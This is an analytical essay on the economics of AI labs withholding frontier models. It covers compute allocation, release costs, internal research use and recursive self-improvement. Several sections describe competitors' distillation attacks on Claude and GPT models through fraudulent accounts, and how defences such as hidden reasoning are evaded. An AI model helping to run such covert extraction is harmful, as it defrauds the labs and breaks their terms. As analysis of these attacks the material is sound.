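Compute for free users cost Anthropic up to another $640 million in the first half of 2026. Including free users, customers accounted for at most about a third of compute spending, and the rest went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The shares of chips may differ, and Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split.

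Anthropic also says that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". A company has a reason to tell investors that demand is strong, but it is also legally liable for false statements in a prospectus. Anthropic's spending fits the claim, since it buys short-term capacity at a higher cost per unit when it runs out. For example, Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use Nvidia chips.

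The shortage extended beyond Anthropic. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. Epoch AI found that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

Some evidence from November suggests that chips were becoming less scarce. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times over the year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The labs' price cuts are less clear evidence, because a lab that learns to serve each answer with fewer chips can cut its price while all its chips are still busy. OpenAI also attributes the lower cost of using its new models partly to shorter output.

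### The allocation rule

A simple model makes the trade-off precise. A lab has a fixed amount of compute, C. It uses x units to serve customers and keeps C − x for itself. Let R(x) be the revenue from customers, after costs other than compute, and V(C − x) the value the lab gets from its own use. The lab chooses x to make the total as large as possible:

total = R(x) + V(C − x)

Both curves flatten as compute grows. The lab serves the customers who pay most first, and it runs its most promising experiments first. At the best split, the last unit of compute earns as much outside as inside:

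R′(x) = V′(C − x)

Here R′ is the extra revenue from one more unit of serving, and V′ is the extra value from one more unit of internal use. If the two differed, the lab could gain by moving a unit to the use with the higher return.

Here is a hypothetical example, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Let C = 100, R = 60√x and V = 80√(100 − x). The rule becomes

30/√x = 40/√(100 − x)

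which gives x = 36. The last unit earns 5 in either use.

| Compute for customers | Revenue | Value of internal use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 9 | 180 | 763 | 943 |
| 36 | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |
| 64 | 480 | 480 | 960 |
| 100 | 600 | 0 | 600 |

The lab does best by using 36 units to serve customers and keeping 64, for a total of 1,000. If it releases nothing, it gets 800, so release adds 200. A small release achieves most of that gain, because the first 9 units go to the customers who will pay most and add 143.

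Now suppose the lab has only 25 units of compute. The best split is 9 for customers and 16 for the lab, the same proportions as before. The last unit earns 10 instead of 5, and the price customers pay per unit, R/x, doubles from 10 to 20. A shortage can therefore explain high prices, usage caps and a wait for the cheaper plans, as with GPT-4.5. It doesn't explain selling nothing, because the lab can raise its price until demand fits the compute it is willing to spare.

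There is an exception. The square-root curve assumes that the first customers will pay almost any price for a tiny amount, and real customers have budgets. A lab sells nothing if even the keenest customer would pay less than the lab loses by giving up its first unit of compute:

R′(0) ≤ V′(C)

In the example, V′(C) is 4 when the lab has 100 units and 8 when it has 25, so scarcity raises the price customers must pay to outbid the lab's own use. That doesn't show whether a lab's own use is ever worth more than its best customers would pay. Anthropic has some very keen customers, with about 250 organisations spending $10 million a year or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

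According to the filing, Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. The rule concerns the last dollar spent, which earned less than this average. If revenue grows with the square root of spending on serving, the last dollar earned half the average, or about $3.40, before partner fees and marketing. As a rough estimate, then, if Anthropic followed the rule, it must have valued its last dollar of research compute at about $3.40 as well.

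Some researchers would put the internal value higher. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. In 10 interviews, limited compute came up as a reason to keep models internal once they can contribute meaningfully to AI research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. If that were true of the last dollar Anthropic spent on compute for internal research, the company should have served fewer customers than it did. But the participant was not reporting a measurement, and the first dollar spent on automated research is probably worth far more than the last.

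Treating a lab's compute as fixed is a fair approximation over a few months, because extra chips are expensive at short notice and Anthropic links its revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Over longer periods, a lab can rent more compute, and should do so until the last unit earns only what it costs.

### Fixed costs of release

Some costs of release don't depend on how many customers a lab serves. The lab has to test the model for misuse, build safeguards, write documentation and support the product. Both GPT-6.2 models reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and Exame reports that the company tightened its restrictions on high-risk requests. Anthropic has strengthened its protections against rivals copying its models by distillation, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic has also said it won't retire Fable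 5.2 before 9 November 2027, which commits it to a year of support.

Call these costs F. In the example, release is worth 200 when the lab has 100 units of compute, so the lab should release the model only if F is below 200. With 25 units, release is worth 100. In general,

gain from release = 20√C − F

If the fixed cost F is 150, the lab with 100 units gains 50 by releasing the model, and the lab with 25 units loses 50. Scarcity and fixed costs together can therefore keep a model off the market when scarcity alone would not.

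A lab also has to recover a model's fixed costs before a better model replaces it. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's top model for about 75 days, from 3 September to 17 November. If the 200 in the example were a full year's gain, 75 days would bring in about 41, and even a modest fixed cost could cancel that out. GPT-6.1 Astra would have had even less time, since OpenAI planned to release it in October. The reported reason for shelving it was safety, but the short interval meant OpenAI gave up less money by doing so.

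Labs also have to do some of this work whether or not they release a model, because their staff need a usable and reasonably safe tool. F therefore includes only the additional work that outside customers require.

### Selling a smaller model instead

A lab can also distil its large model into a smaller, cheaper one and sell only that. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected labs to do this with their large base models, because serving them is uneconomical and rivals might distil them.

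The example shows why this can pay. Suppose that the small model does each task with a quarter of the compute and that customers pay 80% as much per task. Revenue becomes

R = 0.8 × 60√(4x) = 96√x

The lab now does best by giving customers 59 units of compute, which raises its total from 1,000 to about 1,250. It can still use the large model for its own work. Customers get more of the lab's compute than before but have no access to its strongest model. At these costs, the small model is the better one to sell whenever customers will pay more than half as much per task for it as for the large one.

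OpenAI's current prices make that fourfold saving realistic. GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, about a quarter of what GPT-6.2 Astra cost, and scored 57 to Astra's 62. Mynavi News reports that the older GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as Sol, so in November customers could buy September's top performance at Sol's price. On one programming benchmark, Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost.

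Yet OpenAI sells Astra as well as Sol, and Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 alongside the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, which it recommends for most everyday work. Some customers will pay a lot for slightly better performance, and a lab that offers only the smaller model loses that revenue. Selling both makes sense as long as the extra revenue covers the larger model's fixed costs.

Claude 3.5 Opus is the best-known claimed case of a lab withholding a larger model and selling only a smaller one. SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic did this because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, once improved with training data from Opus, cost much less to run. Amodei rejected part of this account in his January 2025 essay, writing that 3.5 Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model" and calling the contrary accounts rumours.

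Amodei's denial is broad and he is in a position to know, while SemiAnalysis did not publish evidence that outsiders could check. But SemiAnalysis was describing the October 2024 version of Sonnet, so both accounts could be true if Amodei had only the June version in mind.

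## Copying by competitors through distillation

A lab can use its strongest model to train a smaller one, as SemiAnalysis said Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Opus. Once the strong model is on sale, competitors can train their own models on its outputs too. A lab may therefore hold a model back even when it has enough chips to serve it and customers who would pay. Protecting a competitive advantage came up in 12 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues as a reason to keep research-capable models internal, slightly more often than limited compute. Worry about the capabilities spreading came up in six.

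### How a competitor learns from a model it can buy

A competitor sends questions to the stronger model, the teacher, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. In the simplest method, training lowers the student's log-perplexity on the teacher's text, so the student gets better at predicting what the teacher would write.

A lab that distils its own model has richer data, because it can see the probability the teacher model gave to every possible token. Outsiders usually have only the outputs, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading labs. How much their student model gains depends partly on how many outputs they collect and how much compute they have for training.

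A competitor that distills a strong model saves much of the work of finding out what a good answer looks like. Difficult training questions need worked solutions, and specialists charge a lot to write them. Reinforcement learning also requires many graded attempts, and a strong model can do the grading. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, quotes a former Alibaba engineer on the appeal of getting repeated use from one expensive query. In one example from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

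A competitor using distillation still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on. Reuters concludes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

### What transfers and what doesn't

Narrow skills can be very cheap to copy. *StepGap* (2026) describes a model that checks whether each step of a multi-part answer has evidence behind it. A student model with 7 billion parameters reached 87% of its teacher's score. Training took two hours on one chip, and using the teacher cost $8 in fees.

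Broader tasks transfer unevenly. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) reports on a student with fewer than a billion parameters that learned to summarise text. It measures how far the student moved towards its teacher:

share of the gap closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

Distillation closed 92% of the gap between student and teacher on summary length, but only 12% on faithfulness to the source. A student can apparently learn the form of good answers much more easily than the judgement behind them. These percentages can be misleading when the teacher and student start close together, because a small gap makes the ratio unstable.

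Distillation can even make a student model's reasoning worse. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) trained six Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on public datasets of teacher models' reasoning, then gave them five mathematics tests. In most configurations, the students scored lower than before the training. They could already reason well, and imitating another model's method disrupted that ability. Earlier studies of the same question could not detect this loss because they compared students only with one another after training.

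The most accurate model is not always the best teacher. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers with almost identical accuracy, 58.98% and 58.92%, but the second reasoned much more briefly. With the second teacher, the student's accuracy fell from 58.96% to 56.88%, probably because a smaller model can't reproduce such brief reasoning and needs the intermediate steps.

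The student models in these experiments were all small and trained on modest amounts of data. A well-funded lab can collect millions of answers, select those that address its own model's weaknesses, and then train the model further with reinforcement learning. The experiments show that copying takes skill, but they do not establish an upper limit on what such a lab could gain.

### The accusations of 2026

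In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What the lab was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically sensitive questions answered in a form acceptable to censors |
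| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multistep reasoning, use of tools, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, use and coordination of tools |

Collecting 16 million answers would cost far less than developing a leading system from scratch, which takes hundreds of millions of dollars. If the average answer had 1,000 tokens (an assumed figure), the answers would total 16 billion tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's current price of $40 per million tokens, they would cost $640,000, plus a charge for the questions. Answers ten times as long would cost $6.4 million.

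Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that time, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If this account is right, a competitor can start copying a model within a day of its release.

TechInformed reported that none of the three labs had responded publicly at first. Sceptics argued that Anthropic was poorly placed to complain about others learning from its work, because it had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case (Fortune, 2026).

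The numbers grew during the year. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described distillation attacks by seven Chinese labs since February. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba between May and July, over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

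OpenAI has made similar claims since early 2025. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused DeepSeek of "inappropriately" distilling OpenAI's models to train its reasoning model, R1. In autumn 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped a campaign in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked the core of it to people associated with Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that OpenAI did not know whether a single actor was behind all the activity, which was "not necessarily successful". Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

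The US government went further than the labs. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) and the FBI named six Chinese firms and called distillation the "core" of their development strategy. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Reuters found that in private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft.

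Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. American labs benefit when governments restrict their cheapest competitors, and in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture. Advocates of open models fear that rules against distillation would also restrict models developed without it. Outsiders can't inspect the account records on which Anthropic and OpenAI base their attributions. The Reuters documents, which don't come from the labs, show Chinese companies and universities routinely training on American models' answers, but they don't show who ran the covert campaigns. The number of exchanges a lab collected doesn't measure how much its model improved.

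### How far behind the open models are

If copying worked very well, Chinese labs, most of which publish their best models' weights, should be only a short time behind the American frontier. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about three months on average from January 2023 to October 2025, and by about four months since January 2026. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones across dozens of tests.

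A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, citing engineering, algorithms, data and model design as well as distillation. 80,000 Hours likewise credits the talent of Chinese researchers and DeepSeek's skill at getting more out of fewer chips. The effect of distillation can't be isolated because nobody can observe how far behind the same labs would be without it.

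By Anthropic's count, copying through distillation increased greatly in 2026, yet Epoch AI's estimate of competitors' lag behind American labs grew from three months to four. Copying may still have helped competitors, since American labs have far more compute and the lag might otherwise have grown more.

The measured lag between closed and open models also depends on when closed labs release theirs. If a lab finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and an open model matches it in July, the measured lag is four months, even though the open model came six months after the closed one was finished. Withholding models for longer therefore makes competitors look closer than they are.

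DeepSeek's olympiad result helps test whether competitors need access to a model to match it, because OpenAI had not released the model that set the standard. DeepSeek reported matching that model after roughly the usual lag for open-weight models. DeepSeek may still have learned from other companies' public models or from solutions already online.

### Protecting a model that is on sale

A lab can make its model harder to copy without taking it off the market, but each way of doing so has drawbacks for honest customers.

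Hiding the model's reasoning is the most direct defense against distillation. The intermediate steps can contain information that the answer leaves out, so labs typically show customers a summary or nothing. OpenAI reports in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures come from OpenAI's own automated tests, and real competitors may use different methods. Honest customers lose a way to check how the model reached an answer, and they usually still pay for the hidden tokens.

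Hidden reasoning may also protect less than labs hope. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy trained on the exact reasoning, and the other on what customers see, including summaries. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it stayed ahead only when both copies used the largest amount of compute tested to answer. With less compute, the other copy did better. OpenAI still concluded that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that, after reinforcement learning, only a small gap remains between students trained on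 full reasoning and those trained on summaries. A competitor that has to do its own reinforcement learning loses some of the savings from distillation but can recover most of the ability.

Anthropic tightened its verification of educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters used those routes most often. Students and new companies, the customers with the least money and paperwork, now have to prove more about their identity before they can start work.

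A usage cap low enough to stop copying spread across many accounts would also stop much ordinary use. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) describes a June letter to two senators in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days from almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba. That averages about 26 exchanges a day per account, which a programmer can easily reach in a morning.

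Labs look for signs of distillation and close suspicious accounts. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Mistakes are likely because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, every common distillation method also has legitimate uses. A teacher who asks for worked solutions to hundreds of physics problems sends much the same requests as a competitor. A false alarm could interrupt a user's work, as with OpenAI's cyber safeguards. The company warned in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that these safeguards might flag legitimate work, and that a flagged task sent through the API would stop.

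Contract terms cost the lab almost nothing, but they mainly restrain companies that intend to obey them. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from training competing models on their outputs, though OpenAI allows some exceptions. A software firm that wants to train a small model on answers it has paid for must work out whether that counts as competing. The threat of sanctions probably matters more to foreign labs. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and export restrictions would be options against firms whose distillation amounts to theft.

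Regional bans exclude the most people at once. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, for what it says are national security reasons. Even a hospital in Shanghai that would never train a model can't become a customer. If Anthropic's figures are right, Chinese labs used Claude on a very large scale despite the ban.

Some of these protections seem to work on the strongest models. Zhipu, a Chinese lab also known as Z.ai, first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most advanced generally available model. According to Infobae, it found Fable's defences too difficult to overcome and switched to the older Opus 4.6. If that is typical, a lab can sell its best model and still push competitors towards copying a weaker one.

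### When a shorter lead outweighs the revenue

The example of the lab with 100 units of compute can include copying. Releasing the model was worth 200 to that lab. Let m be the number of months by which release shortens its lead over competitors, and v the value of a month of lead. Leaving fixed costs aside,

gain from release = 200 − m × v

Suppose releasing a model earns a lab 200 but shortens its lead by two months. If each month of lead is worth 60, the lab loses 120 and nets 80. If each month is worth 120, the lab loses 240, which is more than it earns, so it should withhold the model. Release breaks even when a month of lead is worth 100.

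| Months of lead lost | Gain if a month is worth 60 | Gain if a month is worth 120 |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 170 | 140 |
| 1 | 140 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | −40 |
| 3 | 20 | −160 |

Copying matters more to the release decision when chips are scarce. With 25 units of compute, release was worth only 100, so losing two months of lead to copying makes release a net loss if each month is worth more than 50.

Selling the smaller, distilled model looks better still, because it raised the lab's total from 800 to about 1,250, a gain of 450. Even if competitors learned as much from the small model as from the large one and cost the lab two months at 120 each, the lab would still be about 210 ahead. Competitors would probably learn less, because the small model is a weaker teacher. Fear of copying is therefore a better reason to sell a weaker model than to sell nothing.

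The value of a month's lead is the hardest number to estimate. It includes the higher prices customers pay for the best model, the investors a lead attracts, and whatever the lab can do with the model itself. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told Fortune (2026) that Alibaba's copying could help Anthropic's stock market listing by making the company look strategically important, but could also lead investors to doubt the company's future profits if it can't defend its lead.

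### How much lead withholding protects

*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) argues that the surest way to stop copiers is to keep them away from a model. This protects that model, but a competitor can usually learn from others. The American agencies say the Chinese firms extracted answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If a competitor would gain two months from one lab's model but could gain a month and a half from another's anyway, releasing the first model gives the competitor only an extra half month. If each month costs the lab 120, it loses 60 rather than 240. Withholding therefore protects a lab that is well ahead of every other seller, but does little for a lab that is level with them unless they all withhold their models.

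Delay also has a limited effect. If a lab sells each model six months late, its competitors can only distill from an older model, which may preserve some of the lab's lead indefinitely. But its customers also get the older model, and they can switch to a rival with a newer one. A lab that never sells the model earns no premium from being ahead, so its lead is valuable only through internal use or what it sells later. Fear of copying can explain a delay or a restricted sale, but permanent withholding requires the lab to value its own use of the model very highly.

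Selling a model only to selected customers may prevent much of the distillation that withholding it would. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. It might have missed some, but a short list of known customers is easier to monitor than millions of accounts. Even if a lab never sells access to a model, a competitor that steals its weights gets the whole model.

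## Using the model for research and products instead of selling it

A lab that keeps its strongest model off the market can still profit from it in two main ways. It can use the model for AI research, to develop its next model sooner. It can also use the model to build products and run businesses that its customers would otherwise have built.

### How private use could widen a lead

Good AI researchers are scarce and expensive. Stix and colleagues expect that automating AI research may become worth far more to a lab than selling access to its model, because a company with a few hundred researchers could gain the equivalent of tens of millions more. Staff with a strong model write code, run experiments and find bugs faster, so the lab finishes its next model earlier. That model is also better at research, so the one after it may arrive even earlier.

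The lab gets this benefit whether or not it sells the model, though serving customers takes up chips it could use itself. Selling the model lets rival labs buy access and speed up their own research. Their engineers only have to use the model at work, as other programmers do, so stopping them from training on the model's outputs doesn't prevent this.

Suppose two labs work at the same pace, and one of them finishes a model that makes research 1.5 times as fast. In six months that lab does nine months of research at the old pace. A rival with no AI help would do six, so the lab would gain three months on it. But the rival has a model of its own. If that model makes the rival's research 1.4 times as fast, the rival does 8.4 months of research, and buying the better model would raise this to nine. Withholding the better model therefore protects only 0.6 months of lead. In general,

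lead protected = (speed-up from the lab's model − speed-up from the best model the rival can use anyway) × months withheld

Withholding a model protects a larger lead as models get better at research, even if rivals stay proportionally as close behind. If both speed-ups doubled, to 3 and 2.8, six months of withholding would protect a lead of 1.2 months.

The formula probably overstates what rivals would gain, because it assumes that buying access to a model helps them as much as the model helps its maker. Kwon and Casper point out that a lab can let its internal system read its private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. A rival would have to send its code and plans through the lab's API to get the same help, so it might prefer a slightly worse model that it controls.

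### How much AI speeds up AI research today

Public tests can't show how large the speed-up is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which asks a model to rerun the code and data behind a published paper and confirm the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. These scores are strong evidence of what the models can do, but they are weak evidence of how much sooner a lab finishes its next one. Almost all the direct evidence of the speed-up comes from labs that measure themselves.

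On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of its Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" at AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

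To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), it sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Both steps relied on Anthropic's own models, and no outsider has checked the result. Outsiders may soon be able to, since Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'.

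The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. A researcher who used to finish an experiment in a day may still need a day if Claude runs it and the researcher checks it carefully. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report found that AI made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebases.

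Much of the evidence on speed consists of staff estimates. METR examined Anthropic's earlier risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. METR also thinks Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI does all of it.

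*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects further estimates. Its lead author works at METR, and most of the co-authors are university economists. The table shows these estimates alongside the one in Anthropic's risk report.

| What was measured | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as many | Anthropic |
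| Anthropic staff's own estimate of their productivity with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times as high | Anthropic, by survey |
| Technical workers' own estimate of their productivity with AI, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as high | METR, by survey |
| Pace of Anthropic's research as a whole, August 2026 | Faster, but less than twice as fast | Anthropic |

The figures shrink as the measure gets closer to research as a whole. One reason is that AI speeds up only part of the work. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

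overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, an eightfold speed-up in coding would double the pace of research only if coding had taken up at least 57% of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit itself, because Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September, eleven days before Anthropic did. The company claims to have reached its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September, meaning an AI system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced person a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running AI agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June,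 agents had run for less time in total than people had worked.

Running time is a poor guide to output, since eight hours spent on a failed approach still count as a full workday. OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. Success rates rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though researchers also had many more chips. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures.

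Perhaps more telling, OpenAI's researchers seem to ask colleagues for technical help less often. Several teams held office hours for people whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. The main internal support channel also became quieter, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over its traffic.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using over $600 of inference a day at API prices, and its researcher at the 90th percentile over $7,000. Over 250 working days a year, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. The tokens cost OpenAI less than that to produce, but if the company was short of chips and could have sold them, the revenue it gave up is the better measure of the cost. A lab that accepts such a cost must think the help is valuable, although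 it may not have carefully compared the value with the cost.

This is still far short of tens of millions of researchers. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

Exclusive use of a model would be worth much more to a lab if each improvement in AI produced a larger one. A lead of a few weeks could then grow until nobody could close it. Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI would reach what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even though the lab adds no researchers or training chips.

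Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. It also uses algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a lab needs to reach a given level of capability. The acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. Epoch's data imply a value of about 6.5 for the last term, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, the middle term, which is the proportional increase in research effort per index point, must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that rate, seven extra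 points nearly triple research effort, which is about enough to triple efficiency again without outside help.

For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually raised productivity by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their figure relies on Anthropic staff's own estimate that AI has made them four times as productive since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. Studies at that time could not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and if productivity only doubled, each point added about 4%.

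But an average over 16 points can obscure a recent change. If the whole twofold gain had come with the last four points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The labs hold most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for the share of research spending that any lab devotes to running AI agents. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues could not tell from this how large the share had become. A hundredfold rise could take it from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.3% to 30%.

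Several things could stop the loop even if the threshold is crossed. Researchers need chips to test ideas, however quickly AI proposes them. Some algorithmic improvements help only when a lab also trains larger models. The lab's progress might also speed up only temporarily, until AI has used up the easy improvements.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes much better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. This case gives a lab the strongest reason to withhold its model. The model would greatly help the lab's own researchers but would be only a little better than its predecessor for a bank or a hospital, so selling it would earn the lab little extra and greatly help its rivals.

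Selling a model also creates a feedback loop, in which customers pay for a better model, the lab spends the money on chips and data, and the next model improves. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fuller model and think it already operates in AI companies, though they expect it to be slower. A lab that withholds its strongest model loses that revenue and has to replace it with investment or sales of older models.

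### The example with a higher internal value

The lab with 100 units of compute can show how a more useful research model changes the release decision. Until now, the value of its own use was V = 80√(100 − x), and its revenue from customers was R = 60√x. Suppose a new model makes every unit of internal compute twice as productive while revenue stays the same. Then V = 160√(100 − x), and the last unit earns the same in both uses when

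30/√x = 80/√(100 − x)

This gives x ≈ 12, so the lab uses about 12 units of compute to serve customers, down from 36. It earns 211 from customers and 1,498 from its own use, or 1,709 in total. It would earn 1,600 if it released nothing, so release now adds 109 instead of 200.

If release also shortens the lab's lead by an amount worth 120, as in one of the earlier cases, the lab loses 11 by releasing the model instead of gaining 80.

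| Value of internal use | Compute for customers | Gain from release | Gain if release also costs 120 in lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40√(100 − x) | 69 | 321 | 201 |
| 80√(100 − x) | 36 | 200 | 80 |
| 160√(100 − x) | 12 | 109 | −11 |
| 320√(100 − x) | 3 | 56 | −64 |

Releasing the model breaks even when the multiplier is 144, 80% above the original 80. The true break-even point is probably lower, because a month of lead should also be worth more to a lab whose research has become more productive. If the loss of lead doubled to 240 as well, the lab would lose 131 by releasing the model.

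Selling a smaller, distilled model is still profitable. With revenue of 96√x from the small model and the doubled internal value, the lab gains 266 by selling it, before subtracting the value of the lead it loses. Its net gain is 146 if the lost lead is worth 120, and 26 if it is worth 240. In this example, a stronger research motive leads the lab to keep its best model and sell a weaker one rather than leave the market.

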